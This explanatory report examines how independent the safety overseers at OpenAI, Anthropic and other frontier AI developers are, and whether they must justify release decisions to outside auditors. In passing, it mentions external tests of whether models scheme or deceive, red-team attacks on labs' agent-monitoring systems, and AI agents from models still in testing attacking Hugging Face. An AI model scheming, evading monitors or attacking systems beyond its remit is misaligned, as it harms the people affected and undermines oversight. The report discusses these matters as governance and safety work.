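# Independent safety directors at frontier AI companies and their accountability to outside reviewers

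## What is an independent safety director, and what does accountability mean here?

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a new model, their staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Someone then has to decide whether the results and the safeguards are good enough. Many developers have published a safety framework, which sets rules for which tests to run and which safeguards each level of danger requires. Applying these rules still takes judgement, and it is awkward for the chief executive to exercise it alone while also worrying about revenue and competitors. Several developers have given part of the job to people with some protection from management.

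"Independent safety director" is a description, not a standard job title, and it covers three jobs that have little in common from day to day. Some are non-executive directors, board members who do not work for the company's management, and they sit on a safety committee. One such committee is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Others are trustees, who choose directors but do not rule on models themselves. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. The rest are employees. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs its safety framework, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses the risks of models and recommends safeguards to management. Trustees are the furthest from the chief executive and probably know the least about any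 given model, while employees are the closest and probably know the most.

### Powers and independence

A safety director's title is a poor guide to their authority, which can include four distinct powers. A director with only a right to be informed receives test results but can do little about them except speak up. A right to advise means management must hear the director's advice but can still go ahead against it. A power to delay lets the director hold a release for a limited time, such as until a test finishes, while a power to forbid lets them block it with no time limit. Much also depends on what happens if the director does nothing. A launch that requires the director's signature can't proceed until they sign, but one that is only subject to their veto proceeds unless they object, so a director who hears about it too late has in effect lost the veto.

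Different people often hold these powers. At OpenAI in 2024, according to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), the SAG advised, leadership decided, and the board could overrule leadership.

Companies can be influenced by advice that does not bind them. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) wrote *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* as members of the body that Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about users' posts. That board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 non-binding recommendations, and by its own count Meta adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a respectable record, though partial adoption may mean only small changes, and changing a content policy probably costs Meta far less than shelving a flagship model would cost an AI developer.

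Independence is also easier to examine in parts, which Caputo borrows from American independent agencies. The Federal Reserve's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on securities it holds, so Congress cannot pressure it through the budget. An outsider can check each of these facts separately, and seven such facts are worth checking for a safety director.

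| Part | Question | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who picks the person? | The chief executive | The board or trustees |
| Removal | Who can dismiss them, and why? | Management, at will | Someone outside management, only for stated causes |
| Pay | Does their income depend on the company's growth? | Salary and shares that management sets | A fixed sum that management cannot take back |
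| Term | How long do they serve? | One year, renewable | Several years, fixed and staggered |
| Staff | Who does their analysis? | People on loan from product teams | People they hire and direct |
| Information | What do they see? | Summaries that management prepares | Raw results, and access to the engineers |
| Reporting line | To whom do they report? | The chief executive | The board |

On Caputo's reading, OpenAI's SAG did badly in October 2024. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and the framework gave members no removal protection (a rule limiting who may dismiss an office-holder and on what grounds). The board relied on the SAG and the team beneath it to learn about the risks. That arrangement is now in the past, but it shows why one cannot simply average the seven answers. A board could have strong arrangements on the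 other six and still see only what the chief executive's appointees passed up to it.

Yoshino and Lemos ask for more than Caputo does. They want irrevocable funding, fixed terms with removal only for cause, published reasons, and a body that controls its own membership. A body that picks its own successors doesn't have to answer to management, but it may not have to answer much to anyone else either. Written protections can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023, but he was back within days and most of the directors who had voted him out were gone.

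### Where the role sits in a company

Large companies, especially banks, commonly divide the work of managing risk into three "lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised this scheme, formerly called the Three Lines of Defense, in 2020, and Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied it to AI companies. In an AI company, the first line is the researchers and engineers who train and ship models and have to keep the risks down as they do so. The second line is made up of teams such as safety testers, security staff and compliance staff, who both help and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in operations and tells the board whether the first two lines are working.

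Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers should adopt internal audit because it is ordinary good practice elsewhere, but concedes that it adds friction and that senior management can capture it. There is some movement in that direction. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has similar layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

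Safety directors do not all belong to the same line. Committee members sit above the lines and receive their reports, and trustees sit one level higher. An officer who runs the safety framework belongs with the checking teams, but one who also approves launches is making a management decision. The Chartered IIA's *New lines*, guidance for British auditors, says that nobody can be independent of management and also carry management's responsibilities, so someone else has to provide assurance about that work. Another person should therefore audit the officer's approvals, however honest the officer is.

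*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what an internal audit would examine. Some audits test the model, and others the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. A governance audit examines release gates, safety committees, escalation and the power to override, and therefore the safety director's own decisions. The paper rates governance audits as the cheapest kind and the slowest to go out of date, because committees change less often than models.

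The company's legal form also matters. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is a PBC, and Yoshino and Lemos describe the result as a legal duty to balance mission against profit. The duty helps a cautious board justify turning down revenue, but it does not specify how much weight safety must get. A board that can show it weighed both sides has probably done much of what the duty requires. Because the duty applies to directors, it affects an employed officer or a trustee mostly through the board.

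### What accountability means

This report uses "accountability" in a narrower sense than good conduct, which is often all the word means. The definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European public bodies by Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. He treats accountability as a relationship between someone who acts and a forum, meaning a particular person or body entitled to an account. The person who acted has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can then question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences.

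Scholars disagree about the last step, and some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences, since without it a person is only volunteering information. But the consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An audit office that can only publish its findings still counts if a parliament may act on them.

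On this definition, a developer that publishes a long document of test results with each model is transparent, and outsiders need that material, but publishing it is not accountability because no particular body has questioned anyone about it. Consultation before a decision is not accountability either, because accountability concerns decisions already taken. Still, people who expect to answer for a decision tend to adjust it in advance. Bovens had in mind public officials, who often have a formal duty to account for their decisions. In a private company, someone has to create that duty by statute, contract or charter.

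A safety officer who reports to the board, takes its questions and can lose the job over the answers is fully accountable, but to a body inside the company. Board members may share the officer's blind spots, and outsiders may never learn what they asked. An essay in Just Security makes this complaint about OpenAI's SSC, whose decisions are not public. Accountability to an outside review body, meaning an auditor, regulator, attorney general or court that is not part of the developer, is separate, and a company can have a lot of either kind without having the other.

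Accountability also faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that an outsider struggles to tell who was responsible. Regulators and courts often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself to account. But a company could then explain a launch to a regulator in great detail, through its lawyers, without the safety director ever answering a question. In medicine, a disciplinary tribunal examines what the individual doctor did, but AI safety has no such tribunal so far.

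Outside bodies differ in what they can demand. An auditor checks something against criteria fixed in advance, as an accounting firm checks a company's books against an accounting standard. For a safety director, the natural criterion is the developer's own framework, and the auditor would want records and interviews that show whether the director followed it. An auditor hired by the company gets the access its contract grants. If the company refuses more, the auditor can note the refusal in its report or withdraw.

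A model evaluator tests the model. The usual example is METR, a research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Schuett counts METR as an auditor but notes that it does not see itself as one. The distinction matters because an evaluator needs access to the model but has no particular right to be told anyone's reasons. Gomez and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside checks on frontier developers mostly covered specific model capabilities and safeguards, plus security certificates, with little evidence of checks on governance.

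A regulator is a public agency whose powers come from a statute. Depending on the statute, it may require reports and documents, question staff and impose fines, but only on subjects the statute covers. An attorney general, the chief legal officer of an American state, enforces that state's laws on the public's behalf and can usually demand documents and testimony before deciding whether to sue. Many attorneys general also supervise charities, which matters when a nonprofit controls the developer.

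A court has to wait for someone to bring a case. It can then order people to produce documents and testify under oath, and its judgment is binding. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges apply detailed legal standards. It becomes more ambiguous where the law has few such standards, such as for how much testing an AI model needs.

### Two days before launch

Suppose a developer has announced that it will release a new model on Thursday. On Tuesday morning, its safety director receives the test results and must decide whether to approve or block the launch, which can't go ahead without her signature. The biological-weapons tests are complete and reassuring. The team has finished twenty-six of the forty planned hacking tests. None of the results crossed the framework's danger threshold, but nobody can explain three of them. The outside evaluator had four days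 with an earlier version of the model. Finishing the tests would take nine more days, and a competitor will probably release next week.

Suppose she approves, and four months later criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The board will want her reasons. A regulator or an attorney general may want them too, if the law lets them ask, and a court may want them if the hospital sues. All of them will read the twenty-six results knowing that the attack happened.

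If she blocks the release, the chief executive will want her reasons that afternoon, the board by the end of the week, and investors soon after. Perhaps nobody else outside the company will ask, because an unreleased model has no victims and the public may hear only of a delay. But blocking can also be a bad decision. She may have misread the three odd results, or kept a useful and safe product from people for no good reason, and an outside body that reviewed only approvals would not find out.

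A safety director who says no is questioned early, by people inside the company, while one who says yes is questioned late, if at all, by people outside it. If only management can question her, she will feel pressure over her refusals and hardly any over her approvals. If nobody can question her, she is free of both pressures, but she may grow careless or come to share management's view after years of working together, and no one would be in a position to notice.

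Opening her decisions to every possible questioner can also make them worse. Bovens uses the phrase "many eyes" to describe several forums, each with its own idea of good conduct. A director who expects to face them all may pick whichever decision is easiest to defend afterwards. On that Tuesday, she might block the launch whatever the results showed, commission a consultant's report she does not need, or keep her doubts about the three odd results out of the file.

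## How independent are the safety roles at each developer?

At OpenAI, a staff group would advise on that Tuesday decision, the chief executive or someone he had named would make it, and a committee of the nonprofit's board could still stop the launch. At Anthropic it is harder to tell who would decide, even from the prospectus for its November 2026 share listing. Both companies protect senior safety roles fairly well but give much less protection to lower-level safety staff, who see the test results first.

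### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets the rules for the decision. It tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model counts as High in cyber if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI may not release a High model without strong safeguards. Critical abilities would open a new route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

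If testers think a new model has reached OpenAI's High capability threshold, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) determines whether it has and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The SAG then sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which is the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees that decision. If Altman rejected the SAG's advice and went ahead, the group could rely only on persuasion and the hope that the SSC would step in.

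OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of its own leaders. That probably gives members good access to engineers and raw results, but it also means they may be judging a product that their own teams or close colleagues want to ship.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can also filter what reaches the board. In the arrangement that Caputo examined in 2024, the Preparedness Team, which runs the tests, reported to the SAG and could send an urgent finding straight to its chair. But if the team saw a danger and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend doing nothing, and the board might never learn of the dispute.

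The SAG's rulebook has also fallen behind the models. The framework contains no safeguards for Critical models, only an instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified some. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI has since designated its flagship model, Astra, as Critical in cyber without adding those safeguards to the framework. OpenAI had already accepted that the framework needed work, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. The gap matters for the SAG's independence because an adviser can challenge a chief executive more effectively by citing a written rule than by devising a standard on the spot.

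In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and notes that it leaves out the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Both accounts can be true, but in that case the SAG's role rests mostly on company policy, which management can change.

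### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The SSC began as a weaker body. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its four founding members, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. He was still a member in August, when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left in September, apparently to address concerns about conflicts of interest (Fortune, 2024), and Kolter now chairs the committee.

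The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are clearest in the commitments OpenAI made in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation and needed two attorneys general not to object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the SSC can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would otherwise permit the release. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Even so, OpenAI would now find it harder to withdraw those powers quietly.

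The part about thresholds is important because the committee could use it to hold back a model over three unexplained results, even if the model had passed every test. Without it, management could answer any objection by showing that the model had passed.

It is less clear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval before a launch or only has to stop if the committee objects. The Delaware wording describes a power to intervene. Not For Private Gain finds in the restructuring agreements an approval right over the commercial company's actions on safety and security, which sounds more like a requirement to get approval first. OpenAI has not explained which actions count or published the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what happens if the committee hears about a launch too late.

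It is also unclear whether the committee could stop a training run. Its oversight covers both development and deployment, but the strongest measure named in the Delaware commitments is halting a release. An order to pause training might count as one of the "mitigation measures" the committee can require, though OpenAI's lawyers might argue that it does not. The power to halt a release would not have applied to the models whose agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because those models were still in testing.

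### Who sits on the committee, and who could remove them

The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI promised Delaware that it would stay there. Its chair must be a Foundation director and may not sit on the commercial company's board. Kolter, the chair, can attend that board's meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This prevents the commercial board from withholding that information from him, but doesn't help if management withholds it from the whole board. The Foundation could use its right of access to the company's models and employees to find what management left out, if someone had the time to do so.

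The committee had four members in November 2025, including Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran US Cyber Command. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, was on it as of August 2026. Inside Philanthropy notes that he is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. The fourth member was probably Nicole Seligman, who had served since the committee's first weeks. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, which would bring the committee to five members if nobody has left.

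OpenAI's commitments protect the committee better than they protect its members. Under the list that Delaware published, the Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company. The list doesn't specify who may remove a member of the SSC or for what reasons, how long members serve, or what OpenAI pays them. Committee members normally serve for as long as their board wants them. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Bret Taylor chairs both, so the people best placed to replace Kolter are also responsible for the business. On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests, but it is unclear whether choosing committee members counts as a safety question.

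Christiano's appointment makes OpenAI's safety oversight somewhat more independent. The OpenAI Foundation made him a director of the nonprofit, a member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and a non-voting observer on the commercial board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The Foundation's announcement does not cover his pay or whether he kept any financial interest in OpenAI from his years there.

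He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation states that he will recuse himself in that job from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal seems to limit his government work but leave him free to judge OpenAI's models on the committee. It avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses an expert evaluator.

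In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and described the numbers as subjective. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify from outside. Having published these views, he would find it embarrassing to approve a reckless launch if outsiders learned of it. They might not, because the committee keeps its proceedings confidential, as Kolter told the Associated Press.

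### Do the complaints about the committee still hold?

Not For Private Gain made two complaints about the committee's independence shortly before Christiano joined, and his appointment partly addresses one of them. At the time, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the commercial board, although OpenAI had promised a second within a year of the restructuring. Christiano appears to be that second director, appointed more than a month before the deadline.

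Two directors are still not many. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker in November 2026 that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI appointed to both boards after the restructuring, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Such conflicts are fairly common on corporate boards, but most of those boards don't control a company that warns of catastrophe.

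The other complaint, about staff, still seems valid. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the commercial company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. A year earlier, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, had told the Associated Press that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire staff. The announcement of Christiano's appointment mentions no such hires.

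Every known member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has another job. Even Christiano, who can probably read an evaluation report better than any other director in the industry, can't check several hundred test runs in his spare time. Unless it has its own analysts, the committee has to rely largely on the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the teams beneath it, whose work it is supposed to oversee. The committee may have an unannounced team of analysts, and OpenAI has agreed to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs.

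### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic protects the independence of the people who choose its directors. In its account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic says the PBC form allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone who represents that interest. The Trust is meant to fill that role. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, whose only real use is electing directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. By the time of the listing, they could appoint and remove four of seven.

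The Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it named four: Bernanke, Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their experience covers economics, global health, national security and law. Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, whose independence Caputo wants AI companies to imitate, so at least one trustee has held a post protected from removal. None of the four is a technical AI researcher, although AI safety is among the kinds of expertise Anthropic wants trustees to have. They would depend on others to interpret test results.

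Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees. The trustees have since elected their own successors, for one-year terms under the 2023 design. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. The founders' role in the selection could help if they chose people who care about the mission, or hurt if they chose people who would find it hard to oppose them. The original design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. According to Stokel-Walker, changes now need agreement from several parties, which makes it harder to override the trustees.

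The trustees have no direct power over Anthropic's models. They advise the board and management on critical decisions, and they can replace directors if management ignores them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, citing the registration statement, that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to change the board and wait for the new directors to do it. This is a serious power in a slow disagreement about where Anthropic is heading, but it is nearly useless for stopping an imminent launch.

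The founders hold the other large block of power through a company called Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven co-founders still in the group has one vote on how to use it. A majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore decide who fills the three board seats that the Trust does not control, even if all the public shareholders oppose them. The founders' votes don't depend on how many ordinary shares they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report.

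This arrangement protects well against impatient investors. An investor who thinks Anthropic delays too many models can do little more than complain or sell the shares. It protects less well against the founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. If the founders came to favour speed over caution, only the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three, and all four would have to notice the change and agree to act.

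Anthropic's board has had a safety and risk committee since at least the IPO filing. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably has experience waiting for safety decisions, since Novartis must satisfy regulators before it can sell a drug. The report doesn't mention any power for the committee to stop a release. According to the report, Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and corporate governance committee. Most listed companies must keep executives off that committee, but Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust controls the board majority. Nominating committees often help decide who sits on other committees, so her position could affect the safety committee's independence.

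### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the missing decision-maker

The Responsible Scaling Officer is involved much more directly in decisions about models. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The officer also handled staff reports that the company was breaking the policy. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so these details may have changed.

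On paper, the officer had more authority than the SAG, because the officer shared in the decision and the SAG only advises on it. But the 2024 policy did not protect the officer's independence with a fixed term or special protection from dismissal. Jared Kaplan, who took over the job that October, is a co-founder and has a vote in Founder LLC. He held about 242 million Class A shares as of September 2026, according to Financial Express.

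As a founder, Kaplan could probably say no to Amodei with less fear of losing his job than a hired officer would have. But few people have more to gain financially from the company's growth. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which weakens the personal motive, although the charity would also receive more if the share price rose.

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't settle who would decide whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Stokel-Walker found this unclear, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to leave the decision to the board. The prospectus covers share classes and elections at length and warns investors that the company's public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The omission may not mean much, since a prospectus is a document about shares, but investors would presumably like to know who can order the company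 to hold back its best product.

OpenAI's power to halt a single release is better defined than Anthropic's. Anthropic protects its directors better, because only the Trust, which has no financial stake, can remove four of them. Neither company has a named body that can halt a release and whose members cannot be removed by anyone who runs the business.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

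Under the frameworks they published in 2025, the other large developers mostly left these decisions to executives. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sent the response plan for a model with dangerous abilities to internal councils for approval, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, both led by senior people at the company. A council of executives can reject a plan, and its members know the models well, but they all answer to the same management.

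At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards after staff had reviewed the risks. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision, while internal audit and the board had a less direct role. xAI's framework made individual staff members responsible for particular risks. In 2025, none of the four frameworks set up a body like the SSC, with members from outside management and its own power to halt a release. These companies revise their frameworks often, so any of them may have added one since.

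### Would Caputo's reforms help?

In October 2024, Caputo proposed that companies copy independent agencies at two levels, with someone at the top who can stand up to the chief executive and a protected safety team lower down that reports directly to the board. He thought committees working only at board level had already proved ineffective. For OpenAI, he suggested protecting the Preparedness Team and the SAG from removal, requiring the board to ratify appointments when previously leadership only had to consult it, and funding their work from a separate budget that did not depend on the company's growth.

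Since then, OpenAI has made the SSC's powers firmer, and Christiano has joined the committee. But no public change gives SAG members protection from removal or requires the board to ratify their appointments. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has mainly strengthened board-level oversight, which Caputo thought was insufficient by itself.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on its safety strategy, safety cases and ways to monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing the information with an outside safety organisation.

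Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and a third OpenAI council. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also introduced themselves, which suggests that they did not expect everyone who oversees safety at OpenAI to have met them.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who leaks, and removal protection of Caputo's kind would still allow dismissal for a serious breach. But it would require a stated list of grounds and, ideally, agreement from someone outside management that they applied. There is no public sign that OpenAI needed the committee's agreement in this case. The three were safety researchers, and there is no evidence that they belonged to the SAG, but SAG members have no obvious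 reason to think their own jobs are safer.

Anthropic better protects some of its directors from removal. Under the reported terms, neither the chief executive nor the founders, through their votes, can dismiss the four directors the Trust elects. The 2024 policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer no such protection, and Anthropic is not known to require the board to ratify the officer's appointment. Under the 2025 frameworks, the executives who make these decisions at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would fail all three of Caputo's tests. The tests are a poor fit for them, though, because those companies never claimed that the roles were independent.

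Money is a problem at every developer. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the commercial company, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, so it could afford a few dozen analysts. But the value of that stake depends on OpenAI's growth, and Caputo wants to cut that link. The Foundation could do so by selling a small part of its stake and putting the proceeds in a separate fund for the SSC and its staff. That seems to be the cheapest of the three reforms, and it needs no new law.

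The reforms have drawbacks, several of which Caputo admits. A chief executive who meets resistance from a protected team acts more slowly, and resources spent on safety can't be used to deliver AI's benefits. Constantin reported that the new monitoring OpenAI adopted in August 2026 adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. If a protected team asked for several measures of that size, the expense would be large, and management could not avoid it by replacing the team.

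A company that can dismiss a safety officer only for misconduct will also find it hard to remove one who misreads results or blocks everything out of habit. Agencies tolerate this risk partly because courts and legislatures oversee them, and a company would need some substitute for that oversight. Caputo also mentions that American courts have grown hostile to independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, the 2020 case in which the Supreme Court struck down removal protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That objection carries less weight for companies, because the case was about the president's constitutional powers and does not stop a company from promising its own staff whatever protection it likes.

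Caputo thinks some outside regulation would still be necessary even with all three reforms in place, partly because of the failed attempt to dismiss Altman.

The table shows the position in November 2026, except where a cell gives an earlier date.

| Role | Who appoints | Who can remove | Pay | Staff and information | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SSC | The Foundation's board | Probably the same board, with no published grounds | Not public | No visible staff; the chair sees what commercial directors see | Can halt it, even within the thresholds |
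| OpenAI: SAG | Leadership, after consulting the board (2024) | No protection in the framework (2024) | Company employees | Close to the test results | Advises; the chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees elect successors; founders helped to pick the first | Stockholder supermajority could change the Trust (2023) | No financial stake in the company | Four trustees, none a technical AI researcher (July 2026) | None directly; can replace four of seven directors |
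| Anthropic: board safety and risk committee | Probably the board | Probably the board | Not public | Two directors | No reported power to stop it |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Company appointment, with no known ratification by the board | No special protection (2024) | Holder since October 2024 is a co-founder with a large shareholding | Sees the evidence on each model (2024) | Decided jointly with the chief executive (2024) |
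| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI: executives and staff (2025) | Management | Management | Company employees | Close to the test results | Executives decide |

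## Must their decisions be justified to outside auditors?

The safety director who has to decide on Tuesday whether to release a model with only twenty-six of its forty hacking tests finished could face three kinds of outside audit. Only the third would require her to justify her decision. An auditor could test the model by running the remaining fourteen tests. An auditor could also examine the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring would detect a customer breaking into a hospital's network. Or an auditor could examine the decision: what she knew on Tuesday, why she thought it was enough, and whether she followed the company's own framework.

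As of late November 2026, outsiders had tested models and controls at OpenAI and Anthropic. They had come closest to reviewing a decision when they reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which contain the company's reasoning. None of the reported terms requires a safety director to answer an auditor's questions about a particular launch.

### What outsiders examine now

Most outside reviewers examine the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests of how long the model could work by itself, whether it would scheme or deceive, and how well it could plan laboratory work and cyberattacks. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. A bad result could embarrass a director who ignored it, but the evaluator does not review the director's decision.

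Controls have had less attention, though some of the work on them is hands-on. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and published the results in March 2026. In October, METR published results from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A director who relies on monitoring as a safeguard would want to know about such vulnerabilities before signing.

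Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models pose an acceptable level of risk, and it has let METR review parts of several reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such review "confirmation", in which an outsider checks how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. For a 2025 pilot, METR received the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. For the February 2026 report, METR asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as they had discussed.

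Anthropic gave an account, METR questioned it and published a judgement, and a poor judgement could damage Anthropic's reputation. This meets most of Bovens's definition of accountability. But METR was judging the company's written argument, regardless of who had approved it. That argument may not reflect the quality of the decision, because a company can explain a sensible decision badly or write a persuasive defence of a bad one afterwards.

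The reviews also arrive late. METR reviewed the February report in May. Anthropic's August report covers events up to 15 July, and METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November. Late reviews can still help establish whether someone acted well, but they can't help a director who has two days to decide.

Anthropic's trustees could make more use of external reviews. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of the August report but had not done so, and that it should at least request one next time. METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, have taken on reviews of parts of the report by arrangement with the company. A review requested by the trustees would presumably also go to them, and they can replace four of the company's seven directors if they are dissatisfied with the findings.

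### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its operative text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it, including the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

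1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The accord singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
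4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

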